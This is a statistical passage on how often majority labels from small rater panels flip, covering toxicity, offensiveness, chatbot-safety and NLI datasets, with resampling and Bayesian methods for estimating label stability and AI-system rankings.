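To simulate ways of spending a labelling budget, Pandita and colleagues fitted beta distributions to two large collections of value-laden ratings. The Stanford toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters. Its fitted parameters were 1.37 and 1.33, which give a mean of 0.51 and an ICC(1) of 0.27. This distribution is broad, so support rates of all sizes are fairly common. In the D3code dataset, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness. Its fitted parameters were 6.08 and 2.88, which give a mean of 0.68 and an ICC(1) of 0.10. Most of its items have a moderate majority for the same label, and few are close to unanimous.

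All the dataset figures below are calculated from these two fitted models, not observed flips, and there are reasons to treat them as rough. The published check on the fits compares the average share of each label in the model with the share in the data, and the differences are small (0.011 for toxicity and 0.003 for offensiveness). But the spread of support rates determines ICC(1) and the flip rate, and a model can get that spread wrong even when it matches the average label share perfectly.

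The toxicity data also have few ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) describes five ratings per comment, on a five-point scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic", but the fitted model has only two categories. Comparing two separate panels of three takes six raters, one more than any comment had, so the estimate depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve. Kraemer similarly warned that telling whether patients form two distinct groups or a continuum requires many independent judgements of each patient, which are hard to get.

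With those cautions, the calculation is short. Two raters disagree on an item with probability 2p(1 − p), and its average over a beta distribution is

2ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

This comes to 36% of items for toxicity and 39% for offensiveness. For two panels of three, the flip rate 2e(1 − e) simplifies to 6u² + 8u³, where u = p(1 − p). For the fasting answer, u is 0.24 and the formula gives the same 46% as before. The averages of u² and u³ over a beta distribution also have exact formulas, which give an average flip rate of 29% for toxicity and 32% for offensiveness.

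| Raters per panel | Flip rate, toxicity model | Flip rate, offensiveness model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 39% |
| 3 | 29% | 32% |
| 5 | 25% | 27% |
| 25 | 13% | 14% |
| 101 | 7% | 7% |

If the models are about right, relabelling either dataset with new panels of three raters would change three in ten verdicts. Going from one rater to three removes only about a fifth of the flips. For large panels of k raters, the flip rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes about four times as many raters.

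As panels grow, the flips also become more concentrated in items that closely divide raters. In both models, about a quarter of the items have a support rate between 0.4 and 0.6. In the toxicity model, these items produce about two fifths of the flips between panels of three but about three quarters of the flips between panels of 25, because the larger panels reach stable verdicts on most of the other items.

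For users who need a dependable label on each item, the share of items with a low panel error may be more informative than the average flip rate. With three raters, the panel error is at or below 5% only when at least 86.5% of the population agrees. About 19% of the items in the toxicity model and about 10% in the offensiveness model meet that condition. With five raters, the required agreement falls to 81%, which 29% of the items in the toxicity model and 20% in the offensiveness model reach. The customary panel of three to five raters therefore leaves most items in both models with an error above 5%.

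Estimating panel error from a dataset's average level of agreement makes panels look more accurate than they are. In the toxicity model, the average item has 72% of people on the majority side. If every item had exactly that level of agreement, going from one rater to three would cut the panel error from 28% to 19%. With the spread of support rates in the model, three raters cut it only to 21%. Dorner and Hardt explain that this happens because the accuracy of a majority vote rises less and less steeply as the accuracy of a single rater goes from one half to one, so items above the average gain less than items below it lose. They conclude that assuming equal accuracy on all items can only overestimate the quality of majority labels.

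The models also assume that each comment gets a fresh draw of raters, although in the toxicity data the same people rated a batch of 20 comments. If the raters for each batch are a random sample, sharing raters does not change the expected flip rate, but it makes the flips cluster. Replacing a strict panel with a lenient one could reverse many verdicts in a batch, so the number of flips in a small dataset could be far from the expected number. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated how this affects comparing two AI models on accuracy. They could tell the models apart with 500 labels when they drew raters separately for each comment, but needed 2,500 when they kept the batches together.

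### What a yes-or-no verdict costs in reliability

The two models have similar flip rates, but their reliabilities differ by more than a factor of two because reliability is corrected for chance agreement. A low reliability therefore does not always mean a high flip rate. In the toxicity model, two panels of three agree on 71% of items, whereas verdicts on two randomly chosen items would match 50% of the time. Agreement is thus 21 points above chance out of a possible 50, which gives a k-rater reliability of about 0.42. In the offensiveness model, panels of three agree on 68% of items, but they give 74% of items the same label, so two unrelated verdicts would match 61% of the time and the reliability is only about 0.18.

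The same ratings are more reliable as averages (here, vote shares) than as verdicts.

| Raters per panel | Average, toxicity | Majority verdict, toxicity | Average, offensiveness | Majority verdict, offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The averages follow the Spearman–Brown formula, but the formula overestimates the reliability of majority verdicts in every row after the first. With 25 raters per item, it predicts a reliability of 0.74 for offensiveness, but the verdicts reach only about 0.50.

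Turning a vote share into a yes or a no makes it less reliable because it discards information. With three raters, there are four possible vote shares but only two verdicts. Votes of 3–0 and 2–1 give the same verdict, while votes of 2–1 and 1–2 give opposite verdicts, even though each pair differs by one rater's vote. For the fasting answer, 72% of panels of three split 2–1 one way or the other. If one panel splits 2–1 and another 1–2, their verdicts disagree completely even though their vote shares are only a third apart.

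Kraemer described the same loss for medical measurements. Doctors may turn a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure, into a diagnosis by checking whether it exceeds a cutoff. If the measurement has a reliability of 0.70, the diagnosis has a reliability of at most 0.494. Reliability reaches that maximum when the cutoff splits the patients in half, and falls as the cutoff moves toward either extreme.

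Sometimes, however, the majority verdict is more reliable than the average. One example is the earlier set in which half the items have a support rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1. With three raters per item, the average has a reliability of 0.84 and the majority verdict 0.89. These items fall into two groups, so the difference between a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote is only noise, which the majority verdict discards. Kraemer also noted that if a population truly consists of two groups, describing it on a finer scale lowers reliability. Spam might be like this, with most messages obviously spam or obviously not.

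In the toxicity and offensiveness models, support rates form a continuum with many items near the middle, where reducing the votes to a yes-or-no verdict hurts reliability most. In both models, the majority verdict of five raters is slightly less reliable than the average of three. A dataset that publishes vote shares from panels of three would therefore be somewhat more reliable than one that publishes only the majority label from panels of five.

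## Estimating stability by resampling the raters

Calculating a flip rate requires each item's support rate, but newly collected ratings provide only a few votes per item. Resampling treats those votes as the population, repeatedly draws panels from them, and counts how often the verdict changes. The method is easy to run and works for any rule that turns votes into a verdict. But its estimates can be badly wrong when items have few votes or when the same people rated many items, and both conditions are common.

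### The bootstrap step by step

The usual version is the bootstrap, which Wong and Paritosh also used to imitate a replication of the word-similarity ratings. For an item with k ratings it works like this:

1. Draw k ratings at random from the item's own ratings, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some ratings will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Take the majority verdict of the redrawn ratings.
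3. Repeat about 1,000 times, and record how often the redrawn verdict differs from the original one.
4. Do the same for every item, and report the results for individual items as well as the average.

If four of five raters call an answer harmful, each draw has an 80% chance of producing a "harmful" vote, and the redrawn verdict is "not harmful" 5.8% of the time. This equals the panel error for five raters and a support rate of 0.8, because the bootstrap uses the observed vote share in place of the true support rate in the binomial formula. With 1,000 repetitions, the simulated figure will usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of 5.8%. For a single yes/no item, the formula can replace the simulation. Simulation is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as a ranking of several AI systems.

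The share recorded in step 3 estimates panel error, because the fixed original verdict stands in for the population majority. Comparing the redrawn verdicts with each other estimates the flip rate. In the example, two redrawn panels disagree 10.9% of the time, nearly twice the panel error.

### Drawing small panels from a deep pool

When dozens of people have rated each item, a more direct method is to draw k of them without replacement and compare their verdict with that of the whole pool. Each panel drawn this way consists of k distinct people and the votes they actually cast, so the result shows what k raters would have said.

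DeBruine and Jones used this method for average ratings of faces, drawing 100 panels at each size from 5 to 50. They sampled whole raters, so each person drawn into a panel contributed all of their ratings. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 100 ratings per item. The researchers drew 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 of the 100 and trained models on the resulting vote shares to see how much of the benefit of using all 100 remained at each size. They made only five draws at each size, but each draw required training five models.

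The drawn panel has to be a small part of the pool. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call an item harmful. A panel of three drawn from these 100 gets the majority wrong 35.1% of the time, almost the same as the 35.2% for three people from a large population with 60% support. A panel of 51 drawn from the pool gets it wrong only about 2% of the time, compared with about 7% for 51 people from the large population. The larger panel's error rate is too low because the panel contains more than half of the votes it is compared with.

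Drawing two panels with no members in common avoids this problem. If the pool is a random sample of the population, so is each panel, and the share of items on which the two disagree is an unbiased estimate of the flip rate. However, this takes 2k ratings per item. DICES has 104 raters left after exclusions, enough for panels of up to 52.

For panels of three, six ratings per item are enough to estimate the flip rate without simulation. The two panels always agree if the six votes split 6–0 or 5–1, and always disagree if they split 3–3. If the votes split 4–2, the panels disagree when both minority votes land in the same panel, which happens in 40% of the possible divisions. The estimated flip rate is therefore the share of items that split 3–3 plus 40% of the share that split 4–2. This estimate is very rough for one item but good over several hundred, and it requires no assumption about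 how support rates are distributed.

### Why the bootstrap fails on small panels

Researchers with the usual three to five ratings per item can't draw separate panels of the same size. They may use the bootstrap instead, but it estimates stability poorly with so few ratings.

After a 3–0 vote, every redrawn panel is also 3–0, so the estimated chance of a flip is zero. The estimate is also zero for an item with a single rating. After a 2–1 vote, each draw has a one-in-three chance of picking the minority vote, and the verdict flips if at least two of the three draws pick it. The probability of that is 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³, or 7/27, about 26%.

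These figures don't depend on how divisive the item is. For the fasting answer, which has 60% support, two panels of three raters disagree 46% of the time. But 28% of panels are unanimous, and for those the bootstrap gives a flip rate of zero. For the rest it gives 38%, the chance that two panels redrawn from a 2–1 vote disagree. Averaged over all panels, the bootstrap estimate is 28%, far below the true 46%. On an item with 90% support, the bootstrap overestimates the flip rate. The true rate is about 5%, but the average estimate is about 10%, because 27% of panels split 2–1 and the bootstrap resamples each of those as if the population were split two to one.

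Over a whole dataset, the two errors partly cancel. In the toxicity model from the previous section, the average flip rate for panels of three is 29%, but the bootstrap would estimate it at about 21%.

Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, ran into the problem with 6,393 pairs of images and labels. Five people had judged whether each label fitted its image, answering "yes", "no" or "don't know". They note that five identical answers can only produce five identical answers when redrawn. A 4–1 vote, however, sometimes becomes 5–0, so redrawing can increase the number of unanimous items but never reduce it. In the original data, 3,487 items had a unanimous "yes" or "no". A real repetition of the study should find about as many, because it would sample raters in the same way, but the bootstrap predicted 3,905.

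### A Bayesian estimate

A better approach to small panels is to consider which support rates could plausibly have produced the votes. A 3–0 vote is likely if 95% of people would call the item harmful, but it also happens 22% of the time if 60% would, and 6% of the time if 40% would. Bayesian estimation weights each possible support rate by how well it explains the votes and by the prior, which is how common such rates were thought to be beforehand.

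The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every support rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the vote. After three "harmful" votes out of three, the probability density of p is 4p³. Its area from 0 to ½ is (½)⁴, so the chance that the population majority would say "not harmful" is 1/16. After a 2–1 vote for "harmful", the density is 12p²(1 − p) and the chance is 5/16. After a single "harmful" vote, the chance is 1/4.

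A coin-tossing rule gives the same numbers without calculus. With n votes, the chance that the population majority is on the other side equals the chance that n + 1 tosses of a fair coin give no more heads than there were minority votes. For a 3–0 vote, that is the chance of no heads in four tosses, or 1/16. For a 4–1 vote, it is the chance of at most one head in six tosses, or 7/64, about 11%.

The chance that a new panel of three would reverse the verdict is higher, because the new panel can also miss the majority view. With a uniform prior, it is 1/7 (14%) after a 3–0 vote and 13/35 (37%) after a 2–1 vote. A unanimous panel of three is therefore far from settling an item, even though bootstrapping its votes gives an uncertainty of zero.

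### How the prior matters

With only one to three votes per item, the prior carries about as much weight as the votes. A uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary vote for each label. The table shows the estimated chance that the population majority disagrees with the panel, under a uniform prior and under each of the two distributions that Pandita and colleagues fitted to toxicity and offensiveness ratings. In the offensiveness data, most items have the same majority label, so this chance depends on which label the panel chose.

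| Vote | Bootstrap | Uniform prior | Toxicity prior | Offensiveness prior, panel chose the common label | Offensiveness prior, panel chose the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 0% | 25% | 28% | 8% | 77% |
| 2–1 | 26% | 31% | 33% | 10% | 75% |
| 3–0 | 0% | 6% | 8% | 3% | 52% |

The toxicity prior is close to uniform and gives similar results, but the offensiveness prior gives very different ones. Under the offensiveness prior, when three raters unanimously choose the rarer label, there is still a 52% chance that most of the population would choose the common one. Similarly, a positive test for a rare disease is often a false alarm even when the test is fairly accurate. The 52% is approximate because the fitted distribution is rough, but any prior under which one label has a majority on nearly all items will have a similar effect.

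A uniform prior can also exaggerate disagreement. Homan and colleagues tried to correct their bootstrap by adding one imaginary vote for each of the three possible answers to the five real votes. The predicted number of unanimous items then fell to 2,716, which was further below the actual number than the plain bootstrap's prediction had been above it. Most of the images were probably easy, and a uniform prior assumes that easy items are no more common than hard ones.

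The number of imaginary votes added can decide whether a result is statistically significant. Homan and colleagues tested whether the pattern of people's answers differed between images that a machine classifier had scored differently. The p-value, roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one, was 0.003 when they redrew the ratings without imaginary votes. It was 0.18 with half an imaginary vote per answer and 0.3 with one.

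One can instead estimate the prior from the dataset itself, an approach called empirical Bayes. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) did this in *Scruples* for moral judgements from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask who was in the wrong. The dataset has 32,766 anecdotes, with a median of eight judgements each. Lourie and colleagues fitted a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two labels, and used it to estimate the best accuracy any model could reach. When they simulated the dataset as it was, the estimate was off by 0.1%. The error was 1.1% in simulations with three judgements per anecdote, and also when the true support rates came from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, which the fitted model could not match exactly.

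These errors are small, but they are in an average over thousands of anecdotes. A good prior can show that about a third of the 2–1 verdicts in a dataset contradict the population majority, but not which ones. Like reliability, the prior can't be learned from a dataset with one rating per item.

### When the same people rate many items

Redrawing ratings separately within each item treats every rating as if it came from a different person. If the same people rated many items, this understates how much the results for the dataset would change with new raters.

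Suppose five people each judge all 200 answers in a dataset, and some people are stricter than others, so the share of answers they would call harmful varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The overall share of "harmful" ratings would then vary between panels of five with a standard deviation of about 10/√5, or 4.5 points, and collecting more answers would not reduce this. Resampling raters separately for each answer treats the 1,000 ratings as coming from 1,000 people, which makes strictness seem to contribute only 10/√1000, or 0.3 points. This estimate is too low because strict raters drawn for some answers offset lenient raters drawn for others, even though each rater actually judged every answer.

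Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, works out the size of this error for averages. In Owen's model, a rating is the sum of an overall average, an item effect, a rater effect and a remainder, with variances A for items, R for raters and E for the remainder. If there are N ratings in total, with each item rated by k people and each person rating m items, the variance of the average rating is

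(kA + mR + E) / N

A bootstrap that redraws the N ratings one at a time gives roughly (A + R + E)/N, which leaves out the multipliers. For a very uneven set of Netflix film ratings, Owen calculates average multipliers of about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) adds that giving each rating a random weight, a common alternative to redrawing, is about as bad.

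Owen's remedy is to redraw whole items and whole raters, keeping the ratings where a redrawn item and a redrawn rater meet. A strict rater who is drawn twice then counts twice on every item they judged. This method somewhat overestimates the variance, giving about ((k + 2)A + (m + 2)R + 3E)/N in large datasets. The excess hardly matters when every item has a hundred ratings, but it can matter when each has only three. Take k = 3 and m = 20, with 20% of the variance due to items, 10% to raters and 70% to the remainder. Redrawing single ratings gives a standard error 45% too small, and redrawing whole items and raters gives one 27% too large. Owen notes that subtracting twice the first method's variance from the second's removes the excess, though the result can be negative. He also cites McCullagh's earlier proof that no bootstrap is exactly right for data of this kind.

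This affects the uncertainty of anything calculated across items, including the average flip rate, the share of harmful answers and the accuracy of an AI system. It doesn't change the expected flip rate of a single item, where each rater votes only once.

### Three resampling schemes compared

The 2026 simulations by Pandita and colleagues, which treated raters as people who judge many items, show how much the choice of scheme can matter for comparing AI systems. They used three ways of redrawing the data:

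- *Whole raters.* Draw items, then draw raters, and use every drawn rater's ratings on every drawn item. This requires a dataset such as DICES, in which everyone rated everything.
- *Raters within items.* Draw items, then draw raters afresh for each one from the people who rated it. This ignores any link between a person's ratings of different items.
- *Batches.* Draw batches of items that the same people rated, then draw items and raters within each batch. This suits the toxicity data.

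As in their earlier work, they compared an ideal AI model with a distorted one, but this time they resampled real ratings for both and replaced a fixed share of the distorted model's answers at random. They scored the models on accuracy and on the average gap between a model's label shares and those in a resampled set of human ratings. They asked how many ratings they needed to show, with a p-value below 0.05, that the ideal model was better.

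| Data and score | Answers replaced | Raters drawn within items | Raters or batches kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 (p = 0.019) | 5,000 (p = 0.045) |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |
| DICES, gap in label shares | 30% | 1,000 (p = 0.020) | 1,000 (p = 0.032) |
| DICES, gap in label shares | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
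| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

With 30% of answers replaced, both schemes needed 5,000 DICES ratings to detect the difference in accuracy. But the p-value was 0.045 under the whole-rater scheme and 0.019 under the other, so ignoring the links between a person's ratings made the evidence look stronger than it was. With 20% replaced, the whole-rater scheme did not detect the difference even with 50,000 ratings, the largest budget tried. On the toxicity data, the fivefold budget increase mentioned earlier appeared at both noise levels.

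These results go in the direction Owen's formula predicts, but the exact budgets are less certain. Both models are artificial, and a real model's mistakes are unlikely to be spread at random over the items. Pandita and colleagues also had to draw panels of up to 100 from far smaller groups of raters. A panel of 20 redrawn from a toxicity comment's five ratings repeats the same five opinions, so a 5–0 vote always becomes 20–0. To test whether this mattered, they cut DICES to five raters and reran the simulation, and the p-values behaved much like those for toxicity. The toxicity data may therefore seem to need so few ratings partly because the bootstrap understates disagreement with only five raters, rather than because toxicity is easier to judge.

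### Rankings under subsampling

Resampling raters can also show whether a ranking of AI systems depends on who judged them. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) draws random subsets of the raters, ranks the systems again from each subset, and compares each new ranking with the ranking from all raters. It defines stability as the average Kendall's tau across these comparisons. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, so a perfectly stable ranking has an average of 1.

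They state that a ranking based on majority verdicts can't be perfectly stable if even one item was decided by a single vote. Removing a rater from the winning side can change that verdict, which changes a system's score and may change its rank. Their proof sketch also requires the gaps between the systems' scores to be small enough, a condition the formal statement omits. Without it, the claim is false. For example, if one system is right on 90 of 100 items and another on 20, no single verdict can reverse their order.

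Their data show that the condition matters. In one dataset, three people judged whether each of 953 summary sentences was supported by its source article. The raters split 2–1 on about a third of the sentences, but the ranking of the two summarisation systems never changed because their scores, 0.74 and 0.49, were far apart. Rankings were less stable on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, where raters were unanimous on only 17% of answers. The top two of the six systems scored 0.791 and 0.781 on 160 answers each, so changing two verdicts could swap them. With majority verdicts, the standard deviation of a system's rank across subsets averaged 0.26.

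Bonagiri and colleagues propose replacing the majority verdict with an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct, giving more weight to raters whose judgements seem reliable. On MT-Bench this lowered the standard deviation to 0.20. It made no difference in the two datasets where majority rankings were already stable, and in a very small one, with two raters and 39 answers, it did slightly worse than majority voting (0.59 against 0.50). The method also assumes that every answer has a correct rating, so on value-laden items a person with unusual values can look like an unreliable rater and lose influence. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models could obscure minority views if misapplied.

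*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) gives an idea of how small a gap between two models makes their order unstable. Jha ranked six AI models using experts' preferences and then crowdworkers', and the order was the same. But when the raters changed, the gap between two models varied with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. One neighbouring pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that ten models spread evenly over the same range would have an 86% chance of at least one change in the ranking.

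### What resampling cannot reveal

All these methods draw from people who have already given ratings, so they can't show that those people came from the wrong population. Suppose 60% of the country's adults would call the fasting answer harmful, but only 45% of the online workers available to a company would. A panel of 1,000 such workers will almost certainly return "not harmful", and fewer than one in a thousand bootstrap redraws of a typical panel will give a different verdict. Redrawing whole raters doesn't help, because they are still online workers.

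Jha's data include 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Bootstrapping either pair would never change its verdict. Yet the pairs named opposite winners on 9.2% of these comparisons, and they gave different labels on 23.6% when "tie" is counted as a label.

Small panels can disagree by chance, so a difference between experts and crowdworkers may not explain all of this disagreement. If just under 82% of a single population preferred the same answer in every comparison, and nobody chose a tie, two unanimous pairs from that population would name opposite winners about 9% of the time. The 9.2% is therefore good evidence that unanimous pairs are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the two populations differ. Narayanan's comparison of summary ratings, described earlier, is more convincing evidence of a difference between populations,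 because the two groups' averages were almost uncorrelated although each was reliable.

Detecting a difference between populations requires ratings from both, so that disagreement across the groups can be compared with disagreement within them. For yes/no ratings, the rate at which random members of different groups disagree exceeds the average of the two within-group rates by the square of the difference between the groups' support rates. For the fasting answer, an adult from the general population and an online worker would disagree 51% of the time, compared with an average of 48.75% within the two groups. The excess is only 2.25 percentage points, even though the two populations have opposite majorities, so this check needs many items or many raters.

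## What happened when labels were checked with more raters

The flip rates in the last two sections came mostly from formulas and simulated panels. A more direct test is to show labelled items to many more people and count the verdicts that change. Few researchers have done this, and most who did studied what sentences mean, not what is harmful or wrong.

### Forty raters per chatbot conversation

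For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues collected 40 ratings for each of 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. The 96 raters, from India and the United States, marked the chatbot's last reply "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" on 24 safety questions. They also judged whether the conversation made sense. Four months later, the researchers repeated the study with 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part the first time.

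In about a quarter of the conversations, the safe and unsafe votes were nearly even, with 15 to 25 on each side. If the rater population is split in the same proportions, two panels of three would reach opposite verdicts on such a conversation 43% to 50% of the time, and two panels of five 40% to 50% of the time. With panels of three, these conversations alone would cause 11% to 12% of all verdicts to flip from one panel to the other. Unanimity would be a weak safeguard, since at least a quarter of the panels of three would be unanimous on these conversations.

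These flip rates are calculated from the vote counts. Aroyo and colleagues did not draw small panels or report how many conversations changed verdict between the two rounds. Forty votes are also only a sample. A conversation that 70% of the population would call unsafe has about a one in five chance of getting between 15 and 25 unsafe votes, so some of these conversations are probably less evenly split than they look.

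With 24 questions per conversation, the rule for combining a rater's answers also affects how close the vote is. For the smaller DICES set, *GRASP* (2023) counts a rater's vote as "unsafe" if any of the rater's 16 safety answers was "unsafe". Under this rule, a rater who hit "unsafe" by mistake on 1% of questions would call a harmless conversation unsafe 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶), or 21% of the time with 24 questions. Asking one overall question would keep these mistakes from adding up, but it would reveal less about what the rater objected to.

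### The same raters four months later

Of the 19 people who took part in both rounds, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Aroyo and colleagues suspect that extraneous factors influence raters' answers from one sitting to the next.

The counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers each person repeated. The average rater judged about 412 conversations per round and so gave more than 10,000 answers, which means ten contradictions could be a very low rate. The 3,199 contradictions from one rater are more worrying. No one can have repeated more than 24,750 answers (990 conversations with 25 questions each), so this person changed at least about 13% of the answers they repeated. The other eight raters contradicted themselves fewer than ten times, either because they were very consistent or because they saw few of the same conversations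 twice.

A flip rate calculated from vote shares already includes such self-contradiction, so adding it to the disagreement between people would count it twice. For the fasting answer, perhaps 60% of people firmly believe that it is harmful and 40% firmly reject this, or perhaps each person would say "harmful" on 60% of days. In both cases, two fresh panels of three disagree 46% of the time, because every new vote has a 60% chance of being "harmful".

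The two cases differ when the *same* panel votes again. Firm believers would repeat their verdict every time, whereas a panel of waverers would reverse it 46% of the time. Asking each rater on several days would make the verdict more stable only if the raters waver. The 40% minority consists of people who disagree with the verdict if the raters are firm believers, but mostly of moments of doubt that everyone shares if they waver.

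Self-contradiction does add something new if many raters change their verdicts in the same direction between sittings, for example after a widely reported death from fasting. The support rate then changes, and adding raters to a single round would not reveal the change. Aroyo and colleagues counted changed verdicts but did not report their direction, so their result doesn't show whether raters shifted together or wavered individually.

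### A hundred raters per pair of sentences

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reports the largest direct check, which collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 already labelled items. Most of the items were pairs of sentences. Raters took the first sentence as true and decided whether the second was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one pair, the first sentence described a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second said she was listening to music. Three of the original five labels were "definitely correct", but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neither".

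These pairs came from SNLI and MNLI, two standard test collections. Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original labels agreed. The remaining items came from a third collection, αNLI, in which raters choose which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. Each of these items had one original label, and the researchers relabelled the entire development set, the part developers use for testing.

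| Collection | Original labels per item | New majority differs from original | Changes as a share of the full development set | Two new panels of 100 differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 1 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 3% |
| SNLI | 5, only three agreeing | 25.0% | at least 3.8% | 6% |
| MNLI | 5, only three agreeing | 31.8% | at least 5.1% | 14% |

The 25.0% and 31.8% apply only to the selected pairs, which make up about 15% of each development set. The figures of 3.8% and 5.1% are lower bounds because they include no changes among the pairs that the researchers did not relabel, and some of those verdicts would surely have changed too. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original labels had agreed. The average entropy, a measure of disagreement that is zero when everyone gives the same label, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the selected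 pairs. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) also found varying labels on 12 MNLI items that had originally been unanimous.

With two labels and a uniform prior, the Bayesian estimate of the chance that the population majority disagrees with a 3–2 vote is 34%. The MNLI figure is close to this, and the SNLI figure is clearly lower. The comparison is loose because the task has three labels, so three agreeing votes out of five can also mean a 3–1–1 split. For αNLI, the same prior predicts that 25% of single labels would be wrong, more than twice the observed 10.6%. A uniform prior underestimates the share of easy items here, as it did for the images that Homan and colleagues studied.

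One of the original five labels for each SNLI sentence was the one its writer intended, so the five were not quite a random panel either. Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *More Labels or Cases?* that one person wrote each sentence to be correct, incorrect or neither, and four others then labelled it.

Some verdicts may have changed because the new raters came from a different pool. Nie and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk, where about 40% of applicants failed the entry test for the SNLI and MNLI items, and later blocked another 14% for poor accuracy. They also corrected raters who gave unusual answers on easy practice items, which may have made the remaining raters more alike. The headphones example is only weak evidence that the populations differed. Five raters from the new pool would produce its original majority only about 0.3% of the time, but a collection of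 10,000 pairs could contain up to about 30 such cases by chance, and Nie and colleagues chose this example because its label had changed.

They also ran a check that avoids the change of pool. For 200 items from each collection, they collected another 100 labels from people who had not taken part before. The last column of the table compares these panels with the first panels of 100, and it is a true flip rate, with equal panels and the same recruitment. A two-label model with a uniform prior, updated on the original votes, would predict about 6% for αNLI and 11% for the other two sets. Even with 100 raters on each side, one in seven MNLI verdicts in the sample changed. (With 200 items per set, the 14% could easily be off by five percentage points.)

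The percentages cannot be carried over to harm ratings, because judging what a sentence implies is not a value judgement. Gruber and colleagues assume that each SNLI pair has one true label because its writer had one in mind, and nothing comparable exists for the fasting answer. The percentages do show that many verdicts with a one-vote margin change when a hundred people vote, even when the raters are carefully screened.

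### Five labels in place of one

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, ran a smaller check on 225 SNLI pairs whose text versions had originally been labeled "neither". The first sentence of each SNLI pair was originally a photo caption, so the photograph can replace it. Five people from a group of 21, which included three of the paper's authors, judged each pair with the caption and later with the photograph.

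Each photograph version had a single label from earlier work, and the researchers had picked 75 items with each of the three labels. The new five-person majority confirmed the old label for 83% of the "incorrect" items, 69% of the "correct" ones and 71% of the "neither" ones. It failed to confirm 58 of the 225 labels (26%), although a few of these were ties. Most changes were to or from "neither", and direct switches between "correct" and "incorrect" were rare. With two labels and a uniform prior, a new panel of five would contradict a single label 29% of the time, so 26% is roughly what chance disagreement would produce.

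Riedler and colleagues then tested how much their results depended on individual votes. For each item, they removed one person's two judgements, recalculated the results from the remaining four people, and averaged over the five possible removals.

| Average over the 225 items | Five votes | Four votes |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the caption (entropy) | 0.468 | 0.430 |
| Disagreement with the photograph (entropy) | 0.538 | 0.495 |
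| Difference between the two | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| Distance between caption and photograph votes (0 to 1) | 0.484 | 0.487 |

The comparisons between captions and photographs hardly changed. Measured disagreement fell by about 8% in both versions, as one would expect, because four people usually express a narrower range of opinion than five.

Leaving out the three authors' votes had a larger effect on one result. The difference in disagreement between photographs and captions fell from 0.070 to 0.002, partly because many items then had only three or four votes. The main conclusion did not change, because the original difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

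All these results are averages over 225 items. The averages are stable, but Riedler and colleagues do not report how many individual verdicts a missing vote would change. We can calculate this from their published vote counts. Raters split 3–2 on 39 items with the captions and on 46 with the photographs. Removing one of the three majority votes from such an item leaves a 2–2 tie, so losing one random vote per item would, on average, turn a majority into a tie on 10% of the caption items and 12% of the photograph items.

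### Offensive tweets and personal attacks

Judging offensiveness is closer to the kind of judgement at issue here. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), five raters per tweet voted on whether it was offensive. They were unanimous on about 43% of the tweets, split 4–1 on 29% and split 3–2 on 28%. The paper does not give flip rates, but they can be calculated from these figures.

| Comparison | Tweets with different verdicts |
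|---|---|
| One rater and another rater | 29% |
| One rater and the majority of all five | 17% |
| Three of the five raters and the majority of all five | 8% |
| Two separate panels of three | 21% to 23% |

The 8% understates the flip rate because the three raters are among the five. The last row gives the proper rate. Calculating it exactly would take six votes per tweet, but five are enough to place it within a narrow range.

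The flip rate for two panels of three is the average of 6u² + 8u³, where u is p(1 − p). The 6u² term is the chance that four raters split 2–2, which happens on 17% of the tweets when four of the five raters are drawn. Since u is at most a quarter, the 8u³ term is at most a third of the 6u² term, so the flip rate is at most 23%. The 29% disagreement between single raters implies that it is at least 21%. This calculation assumes that each tweet's raters are drawn at random from one population, but it makes no assumption about how support rates are distributed.

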